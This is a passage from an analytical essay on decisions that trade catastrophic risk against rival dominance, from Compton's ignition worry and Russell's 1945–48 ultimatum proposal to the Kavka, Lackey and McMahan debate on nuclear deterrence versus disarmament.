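Compton probably never used such a threshold. Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe said that she had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was never a matter of probabilities. He also told Horgan that Compton remained afraid of it because he never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The remark about slavery is better attested than the number, but it too is a recollection from long after the war. Both the remark and the number are better evidence of how Compton later thought about the choice than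 of how he made it.

Even if the three-in-a-million threshold was real, nobody could have shown that the project met it. Ord compares the ignition calculation with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion. The bomb was three times as powerful as they predicted. If there was even a 1% chance that the ignition calculation contained a serious mistake, the total risk would stay below three in a million only if the chance of ignition given such a mistake was below 0.03%. Bethe would reply that the physics of ignition was much better understood, and he was right about the result. But the scientists badly wanted the weapon, and they checked their work in secret, without outside review.

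Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough. Pettigrew's argument for giving extra weight to more risk-averse people supports that doubt, since the whole world shared the risk and almost nobody knew about it.

The choice was less stark than Compton made it sound, because a German test could have caused ignition even if the American project had stopped. Under the rule, only the *added* risk counts against the bid, and an American test would have added little if Germany had been certain to test a bomb anyway. Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth becoming a glowing star. But Nautilus attributes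 Germany's failure to pursue a bomb to its scientists' doubt that they could deliver one in time to affect the war.

### After the German threat had gone

Germany ended its bomb programme in 1942, just as the American one was becoming serious. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of work and $1.8 billion in the next three, so nearly all the spending came after Germany had stopped.

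The Americans did not know how little progress Germany had made. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence unit that followed the armies into Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German research was still at an early stage. In April 1945 the mission reached the last German reactor, at Haigerloch, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. His wife had stayed in Poland, and The Independent reports that she died in the Holocaust. In *Rotblat Account*, he gives two reasons for doubt that came before the intelligence from Germany. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely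 to build a bomb first. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut, as he explains in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) calls Joseph Rotblat the only project scientist to leave on moral grounds. Intelligence officers showed his superior a file that accused Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. They conceded the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues could not weigh his reasons.

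Rotblat later said that others stayed most often because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral qualms and left the decision to other people. This is one man's memory after forty years, but Oppenheimer said something similar about curiosity. In remarks quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019), he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you do it first and argue about its uses afterwards.

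Some of this was reasonable, since the intelligence was incomplete until the spring of 1945 and the war in the Pacific was a serious reason to continue. But the Pacific war was not the reason many of the scientists had joined the project, and it called for a new decision. The first test took place in July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Compton might have accepted a risk of extinction to prevent Nazi rule, but by then taking that risk could achieve only an earlier victory over Japan and an advantage over the Soviet Union.

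Ord thinks that some scientists might have stopped work if they had learned in 1942 that Germany had given up. But he also thinks that Germany would very likely have expanded its programme if it had known how much the Americans were doing, so openness on both sides could have revived the race. Intelligence that reached only the Americans might have helped stop the race, if they had also agreed on a point at which to reconsider the project.

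Some scientists tried to change course. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to bring the Soviets in as partners before the bomb was ready, hoping to avoid an arms race. He interested Roosevelt, but Churchill blocked the plan. With hindsight, Ord sees little downside to the plan, because Soviet spies already had the secrets. In 1945 Szilard organised a petition, and a group of Chicago scientists wrote the Franck Report, which opposed immediate military use of the bomb. According to CERN Courier, Compton and Oppenheimer advised the government to use the bomb at once. By the end of that August the United States had the monopoly the refugees had feared Germany would gain, and within a few years some people were proposing to use it against the Soviet Union.

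## Bertrand Russell's call for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union, 1945–1948

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had opposed the First World War and later helped lead the campaign for nuclear disarmament. But from 1945 to 1948 he argued that the West should use the American monopoly on atomic weapons to make the Soviet Union accept international control of them. For much of that time he wanted the West to threaten war, and to fight if the Soviet Union refused. He feared Soviet rule over the whole world and a war in which each side had atomic bombs, and he thought delay made both more likely.

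### Russell's reasoning

Russell made the proposal in October 1945, in an article for the British magazine Cavalcade. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, links it to his alarm at reports of Soviet violence and expulsions in Germany and Poland. Russell wrote that he would "prefer all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis'. Over the next three years he filled in the argument, which went roughly as follows:

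1. The American monopoly would be short. In November 1945 Russell told the House of Lords that the Soviets would probably have a bomb within a few years.
2. Once both sides had bombs, they would sooner or later fight a war that destroyed civilisation. Only a world authority with its own armed force could prevent this.
3. The Soviet government would not join such an authority unless the West put it under pressure, and letting that government rule the world was unthinkable.
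4. While only the United States had bombs, a war might be "so short as not to involve utter ruin".
5. The West should therefore form a confederation, demand that Moscow join, allow time for reflection, and fight if Moscow refused.

The third step relied on an analogy with the 1930s. Russell had supported the appeasement of Hitler and later decided he had been wrong. According to Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, he concluded that concessions to Stalin would fail in the same way. He was inconsistent about this, since he also told the Lords that the Soviets would surely see the case for international control if someone put it to them convincingly.

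Russell thought the ultimatum would make both of the disasters he feared less likely, so he did not need to weigh one against the other, as Compton had weighed Nazi rule against extinction. His conclusion therefore depended mainly on his forecasts. Suppose that a later two-sided war would be ten times as bad as a one-sided war now, and that waiting makes it 60% likely, in line with the six-to-four odds of war that Russell gave in the early 1950s. If the one-sided war counts as a loss of 1, waiting has an expected loss of 6. The early war is then the lesser evil even if Moscow is certain to reject the ultimatum, and it remains so unless the chance of the later war falls below 10%.

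But this calculation assumes that the early war would be decisive, and Russell knew how much depended on that. In April 1948 he ranked the outcomes he considered possible from best to worst: a peaceful partition of the world, an early war ending in American victory, a Soviet victory, and an inconclusive war. He put an inconclusive war last because each side would then prepare for the next one. Partition would have been a settlement, but Russell set it aside because he doubted that the Soviets were sincere about coexistence.

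### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered the Soviet Union a different settlement. Russell later gave its rejection as his reason for proposing the ultimatum, although his Cavalcade article had appeared almost eight months before the offer. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented it on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) had four main terms:

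- **Ownership.** An international authority would manage or own every atomic activity that could threaten world security, including all large-scale production of bomb material. It would license and inspect the rest.
- **Stages.** Control would take effect step by step. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.
- **Punishment.** Violators would face swift and certain penalties, and no great power could use its UN veto to protect them.
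- **Dispersal.** The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

The idea of dispersal came from an earlier American report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that its drafters wanted to balance facilities among countries so that no state would be at the mercy of another if the system broke down. This would have made a collapse less dangerous, but Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within a year.

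Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every state would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the Commission's approval was not enough to put it into effect.

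Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One obstacle was that it began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could have learned where Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn, having given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that under the plan they would have to show both at once.

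Inspection was a deeper problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet weaknesses to a rival that still had the bomb. American forces were shrinking, and many officials wanted to keep the bomb to offset the Soviet army. They also expected to stay ahead for years, so they felt little urgency about preventing an arms race.

Stalin was no keener on an agreement. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he approved a Soviet proposal for international inspection in November 1946. But he also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from the bomb, so his approval is weak evidence that he wanted an agreement. Gromyko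 said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

The failure supports Russell's belief that Moscow would not accept international control willingly, but it is much weaker evidence that Moscow wanted to rule the world. A government that feared American power and had no wish to conquer anyone would also have had good reasons to reject a plan that left the United States the only atomic power during the transition.

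### What could the American bombs have done?

Russell assumed that the United States could win a war against the Soviet Union quickly. Lackey, writing after the government had released the figures, shows that it had very few bombs:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | at most 50 |

The air force would also have struggled to deliver atomic bombs. In exercises in 1947, nearly half the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic attacks, failed to take off. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. The Harmon report, a 1949 military study, concluded that even 100 accurately placed bombs could not stop the Soviet army from moving west.

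Lackey concludes that a war in 1948 would have killed vast numbers of Russian civilians and ended with Soviet troops occupying all of continental Western Europe. He suspects that the ultimatum alone might have had the same result. He does not explain why, but an ultimatum gives warning, and Russell wanted to allow time for reflection. A Soviet government that expected an atomic attack could have used that time to advance, since its forces were strongest on land and an occupied Western Europe would have been a valuable hostage. Russell's policy could therefore have brought much of Europe under the Soviet rule it was meant to prevent.

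These facts change the earlier calculation. Suppose an early war that failed to disarm the Soviet Union would make the larger war certain. With the other numbers unchanged, the early war would be the lesser evil only if it had more than an even chance of success. Lackey gives no evidence that the odds in 1948 were that good.

Russell could not have known the size of the arsenal, which Lackey calls perhaps the best-kept secret of the period. Lackey still faults him for not allowing for his ignorance. In November 1948, a listener at Westminster School in London asked Russell why he expected a quick victory. Russell answered that "some people who knew" had told him so.

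Russell was less confident in private. In May 1948 he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that war with the Soviet Union would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but would still be worth fighting. So he had foreseen and accepted something like Lackey's outcome, although his public case rested on a short war. He added that it would be an "immeasurable boon" if waiting allowed the West to defend its existing lines in Germany and Italy, which was a reason for delay.

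Lackey's figures show that the war would have gone badly. The available evidence suggests that the threat would have failed too, although it might have worked if Stalin had overestimated the arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects and thought he could compensate with larger conventional forces. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, took a hard line in 1945 but turned to cooperation when he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. The diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that public threats could prevent the Soviet government from giving way even when it wanted to. He recommended patient containment of Soviet expansion instead, and Blitz criticises Russell for never engaging with this alternative.

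Russell had thought of something similar. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, points out that the Cavalcade article ends with a fallback in which the United States keeps its monopoly for the time being and protects any country that joins its alliance and makes no bombs of its own. Russell thought this would probably secure peace with far less harm than another war. In this fallback he sought a strong position without an ultimatum, which is much closer to what the West did after 1949 than his main proposal is.

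### Is a threat of war a call for war?

Russell denied for several years that he had advocated preventive war. In 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that he had, and did not repent of it. He also said he would have carried out the threat of war, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

Lackey describes the Cavalcade article as "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". The call was formally conditional, but the condition was that the Soviet Union surrender its sovereignty, and he thinks a demand that extreme makes threatening war almost the same as calling for it. Perkins considers this unfair because the Soviets would have lost only the right to arm themselves and make war, and could have kept their socialist system.

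Perkins also thinks it matters what Russell expected to happen, because someone who calls for an ultimatum and expects it to succeed is not recommending a policy they believe will lead to war. Perkins reads Russell's public statements of 1945 to 1947 this way. In December 1947, for example, Russell said he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". By the following March he offered no opinion on whether it would, and in the letter to Marseille he said he did not expect the Soviets to yield without war. Perkins finds that letter very hard to defend, because calling for an ultimatum one expects to fail is morally close to calling outright for war.

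Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, rejects the distinction. He imagines a serial killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. The killer is just as wicked if he thinks he is unlikely to meet one. Lackey adds that if probability matters at all, the real chance of war counts, not the chance Russell believed in, and that people have a duty to find out the facts before making threats. He also argues that Stalin would have given way only if he was sure that the Americans meant it, which would probably have required a public and irrevocable commitment, so the policy was either an ineffective bluff or a commitment to mass killing.

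The killer is a poor comparison because his resolution has no effect on what anyone wears, whereas a threat is meant to make the other side behave so that nobody has to carry it out. Lackey (1986) himself had described a better case ten years earlier, in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*. He imagines a machine that would automatically retaliate against a nuclear attack and so cut the chance of one from 90% to 10%. He says many people would think it permissible to build the machine even if the retaliation itself would be wrong.

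More importantly, the machine makes war less likely from the day someone switches it on, whereas a credible ultimatum in 1946 would, as Lackey says, have raised the risk of a major war in Europe in return for an uncertain reduction in later danger. To defend the ultimatum, Russell needed good evidence that this exchange was worthwhile, not just a hopeful guess about Moscow's reply.

Perkins has since clarified, in *Russell and Preventive War*, that his point is partly about blame. He separates whether an action is right from whether the person who recommends it deserves blame. An honest mistake about Soviet intentions can reduce Russell's guilt without making his policy any safer. Lackey's question about the real risk is more useful to a government choosing a policy. Perkins's defence would do little to reassure a government strongly averse to the worst case, which would have to judge the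 ultimatum mainly by what would happen if Moscow refused.

### Why a closing window tempts the cautious

Russell's argument is an example of what the political scientist Levy calls "better-now-than-later logic". A *preventive* war is fought because a rival's power is growing. It differs from *pre-emption*, which is a response to an attack that seems imminent.

The logic can lead to war even between states that would both prefer peace. Suppose a leading state has an 80% chance of winning a war today, but its rival will soon catch up and make the odds even. Whoever wins, each side loses the equivalent of 10% of what they are fighting over. Fighting now is therefore worth 70% of the stakes to the leader. After the rival catches up, fighting will be worth only 40%, so the rival will be able to push the leader down to about that share. Both would do better with a permanent division that gave the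 leader 75% and the rival 25%, since the rival can expect only 10% from war today. But the rival cannot credibly promise to keep to those terms once it is stronger. Fearon identified this problem as a cause of war.

A leader can feel this pressure without wanting conquest. A cautious government may feel it strongly because it worries greatly about being weak later. If it also believes that defeat would be permanent, each year of delay seems to bring that defeat closer. The same reasoning could tempt a state to attack a rival's AI projects.

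Yet caution also counts against the argument, because it accepts a war now to avoid one that may never happen. Blitz objects that preventive war treats a future conflict as inevitable, and that attacking makes the other side an enemy whatever it had intended. The argument also depends on correctly predicting how long the American nuclear monopoly will last. General Groves of the Manhattan Project predicted that the Soviets would not have a bomb before 1965, if ever, so anyone who believed him would have thought there were almost twenty years to look for alternatives.

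Russell's forecast was much better than Groves's, since the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. But he mistakenly treated the monopoly as a measure of what the United States could achieve by force. The American arsenal kept growing as the monopoly neared its end, and it passed 100 bombs in 1949. Western Europe was also organising its defence, and NATO was formed that year. In several respects the West could resist the Soviet Union better in 1949 than in 1946, when the monopoly had longer to run.

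On 3 September 1949, days after the Soviet test but before the West had learned of it, Russell published another article urging the West to insist on international control, "even to the point of war, if necessary". He dropped the idea once the Soviet bomb became known. The following April, NSC-68, an American strategy paper, also rejected preventive war, arguing that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and that the victors would find it hard to build a satisfactory international order.

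Russell had already given a reason to doubt his own argument in the Westminster School talk. He suggested there that the West could re-educate the whole of Russia within about thirty years. If Soviet rule could change that much, a Soviet victory might not be permanent. He later used the idea that tyrannies end to argue against nuclear war.

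## Soviet domination or nuclear war: the philosophers' debate

After 1949 the West could no longer threaten the Soviet Union with atomic war without risking an atomic attack in return. The West came to rely on *nuclear deterrence*, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the 1980s several philosophers compared deterrence with *unilateral disarmament*, in which the United States would give up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

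These options differ from the ones in the worked example, since deterrence aims at a stalemate and a country that disarms alone has no agreement to rely on. But they risk the same two kinds of disaster, a shared catastrophe (nuclear war) and the rival's victory (Soviet domination). Deterrence accepts more risk of catastrophe in return for less risk of the rival's victory, as a cautious state does when it bids for dominance. Neither policy offers a large prize, so the philosophers could concentrate on comparing the two disasters.

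### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

In 1980 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described the choice as one between deterrence, which might lead to nuclear war, and disarmament, which might lead to Soviet domination. He considered domination the more probable of the two disasters but the less grave. Kavka judged the policies as a utilitarian would, by their effects on everyone's welfare. He thought neither expected utility nor maximin was a plausible guide to such a choice.

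Calculating expected utility takes numbers that nobody has. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% risk of war and disarmament a 30% risk of domination. If war is ten times as bad as domination, the state should keep its weapons, but if war is twenty times as bad, it should disarm. Maximin ignores probabilities. If nuclear war could happen only under deterrence, a state following maximin would disarm however unlikely war was, even if disarming made Soviet rule almost certain.

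Kavka proposed a new rule, the *disaster avoidance principle*. The philosopher Jefferson McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), quotes it. It applies under three conditions:

- The choice is between potential disasters.
- The chooser has "no reliable quantitative estimates" of how likely or how bad the disasters are.
- The chooser is still confident about which disaster is more likely and which is worse.

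Kavka calls this combination of ignorance and knowledge *two-dimensional uncertainty*. He holds that the rational choice in such a case is the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". But he accepts that if deterrence made nuclear war likely, avoiding disaster altogether would be "a rather forlorn hope", and keeping the disaster small would matter more.

Kavka thought that war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination under disarmament. If those are the only risks that matter, deterrence offers the better chance of avoiding disaster, so the principle permits it even though war would be the worse disaster.

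The rule from the worked example reduces to Kavka's principle of minimising the total chance of disaster when the prize is negligible and the two losses, K and L, are equal. But Kavka believed nuclear war was the worse disaster. His principle leaves that belief out, much as maximin leaves out which disaster is likelier. His best defence is that knowing war is worse doesn't settle how much extra risk of Soviet rule to accept in order to avoid it.

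McMahan found a gap in Kavka's argument. Deterrence and disarmament each carry some risk of both war and Soviet domination, so there are four probabilities to compare. Kavka needs war under deterrence to be less likely than domination under disarmament, and domination under deterrence to be no more likely than war under disarmament. If the second claim is false, you can't tell from the ranking of the four risks alone which policy has the lower total. The invented estimates below illustrate the problem.

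| | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimate A:** deterrence | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| **Estimate A:** disarmament | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| **Estimate B:** deterrence | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| **Estimate B:** disarmament | 0.5% | 11% | 11.5% |

The four risks rank in the same order in both estimates, but deterrence is safer in estimate A and disarmament is safer in estimate B. McMahan thinks the second claim may well be false. A disarmed United States would be unlikely to take part in an all-out nuclear war, and even supporters of deterrence warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let the Soviets coerce the country into surrender. If the claim is false, Kavka's principle gives no answer without the kind of numbers it was meant to make unnecessary.

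*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from a policy of giving worse outcomes extra weight. Kavka's principle is a response to unknown probabilities, so good intelligence about Soviet intentions could make it unnecessary. The curvature in the worked example gives bad outcomes extra weight, and a very cautious state would still do this however good its information was.

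### Lackey's factor of fifteen

Lackey, the critic of Russell's ultimatum, thought the same kind of reasoning led to disarmament. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarizes the case he had made three years earlier in the article *Missiles and Morals*. He compared the most likely nuclear war under each policy, which was a two-sided war under deterrence and a one-sided Soviet attack under unilateral disarmament. He argued that the two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties. If lives are what matters most, deterrence is the better policy only if a two-sided war under deterrence is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack under disarmament.

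For example, if a disarmed United States faced a 30% chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 2%. Lackey did not believe that deterrence made nuclear war that much less likely, so he concluded that utilitarians should reject it.

According to Knowt's *Notes on Douglas P. Lackey's 'Missiles and Morals'*, an unsigned study guide, Lackey's 1982 article applied four decision rules (minimax, also called maximin; dominance; disaster avoidance; and expected value) and found that all of them favoured disarmament. Minimax favours disarmament because a one-sided attack is less terrible than a two-sided war. The factor of fifteen belongs to the expected value rule.

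*Dominance* means choosing an option that does at least as well as the alternative whatever the other side does. The case for applying it here is presumably that no more people die if the United States cannot retaliate, whether or not the Soviets attack. But dominance is a safe guide only when a choice does not influence the other side's behaviour, and the purpose of deterrence is to influence it. Disaster avoidance does not settle the question either, since Kavka used it to defend deterrence. Lackey and Kavka could reach opposite answers because they disagreed about the risks, and because Lackey's calculation was mainly about nuclear war while Kavka also counted Soviet domination as a disaster.

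Lackey's factor of fifteen leaves out whatever people would lose under Soviet rule, though he discusses nuclear blackmail elsewhere. Suppose that disarmament carries a 10% chance of a one-sided attack and a further 20% chance of Soviet domination without an attack. Let the attack count as a loss of 1 and a two-sided war as a loss of 15. If domination counts as no loss, deterrence is better only if it keeps the chance of war below 0.7%. That limit rises to 2% if domination is as bad as the attack, and to 21% if it is as bad as the two-sided war.

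Kavka and the political theorist Russell Hardin both replied to Lackey in 1983. Hardin's *Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament* added disarmament by both sides to the comparison. If deterrence could lead to mutual disarmament, showing that it is worse than disarming alone would not be enough to condemn it. Kavka's *Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament* questioned whether disarming alone was wise. Kavka's 1980 argument already contained a serious objection, that domination would be more likely under disarmament than war was under deterrence. Lackey answered both in *Disarmament Revisited*, published in the same issue of the journal.

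Some defenders of deterrence held that it made nuclear war very unlikely and that a Soviet nuclear attack on a disarmed West was nearly certain. On those estimates, Lackey's own threshold would favour deterrence as long as the chance of a two-sided war stayed below about 6.7%. In his 1986 review of a book by the British philosopher Anthony Kenny, Lackey writes that he has always preferred to argue that such estimates are false. Kenny had replied in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that nobody knows the probabilities and that the aftermath of a nuclear war would be out of proportion to any political goal. Lackey complains that this reply considers how bad the outcomes are but not how likely. He is right, because a disarmed state would still face some risk of nuclear attack, and a government cannot choose sensibly without at least a rough estimate of that risk.

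In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey also asks who bears the danger. The five countries that practised deterrence had a third of the world's population, and the other two-thirds faced a risk that they could not impose in return. Defenders of deterrence could compare this with driving, which also endangers other people. Lackey calculates that a nuclear war that killed 200 million people outside the United States through its effects on the climate would match 10,000 years of deaths caused by American drivers. Deterrence would therefore be at least as safe for outsiders as driving is for Americans only if the annual chance of such a war was below one in 10,000. He doubts that anyone could honestly believe the chance was that low.

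### McMahan's exchange of risks

McMahan wrote his essay in 1983, when people often argued about whether it was better to be "red" or dead. He found the question too narrow, because it left out other countries and all later generations. His argument has seven steps:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for people in the United States and its allies, and for everyone else, including the Soviets.
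2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. Deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it has a significant chance of leading to nuclear war, even within about thirty years.
4. Replacing deterrence with a non-nuclear defence would make war less likely and domination more likely. It would not raise the risk of domination by significantly more than it lowered the risk of war.
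5. The other bad effects of the change, even together with the added risk of domination, would not outweigh the lower risk of war.
6. A policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds only if the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease, and if the policy has no other bad effects that would tip the balance.
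7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament with a non-nuclear defence is therefore better than the existing policy of deterrence.

The sixth step conflicts with Kavka's principle. Suppose disarmament would cut the chance of war from 10% to 2% and raise the chance of domination from 2% to 12%. The total chance of disaster would rise from 12% to 14%, so Kavka would keep deterrence. McMahan could still favour disarmament, because the risk of war, the worse disaster, would fall by eight points while the risk of domination would rise by only ten.

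In the terms of the worked example, McMahan claims that K, the loss from a shared catastrophe, is considerably larger than L, the loss from the rival's victory. The more K exceeds L, the more extra risk of domination he can accept. If war is ten times as bad as domination, cutting the probability of war by eight points justifies a rise of up to 80 points in the probability of domination. The sixth step requires accepting much less than that, so anyone who shares his ranking of the two disasters can easily agree to it. But the step doesn't support disarmament for someone who thinks domination is at least as bad as war.

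Each man concedes that extreme probabilities would weaken his own rule. Kavka admits that his principle loses its appeal if deterrence makes war likely. McMahan accepts that keeping deterrence might be rational if disarmament made domination almost certain, even if the exchange of risks met his test. He also says his argument would probably fail if deterrence made war very unlikely, because disarmament could then do little to reduce the risk of war but could greatly increase the risk of domination. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what the Soviet government would have done.

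McMahan thinks deterrence was dangerous for several reasons. One is that frequent false alarms could lead a country to launch its missiles in the mistaken belief that it was under attack. Another is competition in research. Each side kept developing new weapons for fear that the other would make a discovery that gave it "a decisive strategic advantage". Some of those weapons made a first strike more tempting, so the fear of losing the race itself increased the risk of nuclear war.

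McMahan suggests that, without nuclear weapons, the United States could still defend itself by strengthening its conventional forces, bringing back conscription, forming a local militia or expanding civil defence. The Soviets would have little reason for a surprise attack if there were no American missiles to destroy, and an accidental Soviet launch would not set off an exchange. McMahan admits that a disarmed country would be more exposed to nuclear blackmail. But he thinks the Soviets would hesitate to make threats, because doing so would probably lead the United States to rearm and could frighten other countries into building bombs. Even if the United States surrendered, the Soviets would struggle to control a large and hostile population.

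This is the weakest part of McMahan's case. He calls the size of the added risk "a matter of speculation" but then finds it "hard to believe" that the increase would be significantly larger than the reduction in the risk of war. Rearmament would also take time, which a Soviet government bent on domination might not allow. McMahan could reply that he needs only a rough balance between the two changes. But his fourth step is a forecast about an unprecedented act, and he has no better evidence for it than Kavka has for his own forecast.

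McMahan suggests *minimal deterrence*, the smallest arsenal that would reliably deter a nuclear attack, as at least an interim policy. He doesn't claim that disarming unilaterally is the best policy. Minimal deterrence would reduce the danger of war without necessarily making blackmail easier, and the Soviet response would show whether going further was wise. Kenny's proposals were similar in that he called for deep cuts but wanted to keep part of the submarine force.

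### Is life under domination worth living?

McMahan argues that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination because most people in the West would find life under domination worth living, as he thinks most people already living under it did. A large nuclear war would kill most people in the countries that fought it, so it would be worse for most of its victims.

McMahan argues that people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death if the Soviets won, whereas a nuclear war would give no choice to people who preferred to live. A concern for liberty therefore counts against risking the war. The survivors of a war would also lose the freedoms they had fought for. McMahan cites the historian Michael Howard, who thought any American government that emerged from the ruins would have to be authoritarian. McMahan adds that for many people outside the West, Soviet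 domination might be no worse than the regimes they already had. He asks whether one would rather be a dissident in Poland in the early 1980s or in Iran under the Shah, an American ally.

Counting future generations makes the difference between the two disasters much larger, because a nuclear war might end humanity. One objection is that people who never exist lose nothing, whereas people born under Soviet rule would suffer from it. McMahan answers with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet rule would change who met whom and when they had children, so after some generations nobody alive would have existed without it. If those people had lives worth living, they could not complain that Soviet rule had made them worse off.

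There would still be a reason to want future people to live in freedom, but McMahan thinks it matters more that they exist. He starts from the claim that creating someone whose life will be worse than no life is wrong because it harms that person. If being created can harm a person, it can also benefit them, so there is a moral reason to create people who will have good lives. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. It would also end the development of human culture and take away the meaning of much of what living people do.

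The conclusion holds only if lives under the rival's rule are good enough. If a regime made most lives worse than no life, the harm that McMahan says it is wrong to inflict would recur in every generation under it. The size of the future, which he uses to show that extinction is worse than domination, would then be a reason to fear domination more. He didn't need to consider this for the Soviet Union of the 1980s, where most people plainly preferred living to dying. He also remarks in passing that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever".

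### Jaspers and Russell on total rule

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had taken a much darker view of domination in a 1958 book, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*. The Nazis had banned him from teaching and publishing. According to Bouvier's *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers ?* (2024), Jaspers saw two great dangers, the atomic bomb and total rule, which could reinforce or counterbalance each other. He considered the bomb acceptable in American hands but monstrous in Communist ones.

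Bousquet (2024) explains in *Nuclear existentialism* that Jaspers gave equal weight to the dangers of Soviet domination and nuclear war. He drew on his friend Hannah Arendt's account of totalitarianism and saw both Nazi and Soviet rule as the negation of human freedom. He thought that people without freedom might go on existing but would not have a truly human life. He therefore refused to accept surrender in exchange for safety from the bomb, and held that even "all life" could be staked for the sake of a life worth living.

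McMahan and Jaspers both ask whether life under total rule would be worth living. For McMahan, that depends on whether the people concerned would rather live than die. Jaspers judges a life by whether it leaves room for freedom, so he could answer no even if everyone under the regime wanted to go on living. That is a serious judgement to make on behalf of other people, especially those in countries with no part in the conflict.

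Jaspers thought that deterrence could only postpone a nuclear war, and that humanity would escape one only if individuals changed their moral outlook deeply enough to make new politics possible. Until then, his refusal to surrender meant accepting a risk of extinction.

His appeal to sacrifice has another problem. Hans Morgenthau, an international relations theorist who greatly admired the book, argued in 1961 that nuclear war would make sacrifice meaningless. As Bousquet describes his argument, people can give meaning to their deaths by dying for a cause or by leaving something behind, but a nuclear war would destroy the societies that remember them. McMahan similarly argues that someone may willingly die for their country because other people will live on in it, so being willing to risk one's own life does not imply being willing to risk everyone's.

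In 1945 Russell had preferred atomic war to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis', but by 1961 he had changed sides. Chapter 4 of *Has Man a Future?* (Russell, 1961) is called "Liberty or Death?", after the American revolutionary Patrick Henry's demand for one or the other. Some anti-Communists used Henry's words to mean that a world without people would be better than a Communist world. Russell thought this misused them, since Henry's death might have helped win liberty for others. A nuclear war could end the human species or leave scattered bands of plunderers, and at best it would produce harsh governments that rationed every necessity. None of these outcomes would be the ordered liberty Henry wanted.

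Russell then argued that even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies believed, later generations might improve it. He wrote that there had been many dreadful tyrannies, but "in time, they have been reformed or swept away", and that improvement remained possible for as long as people existed. He applied the same reasoning to Communists who would prefer extinction to an anti-Communist victory. He also denied that either side had the right to kill millions of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the conflict.

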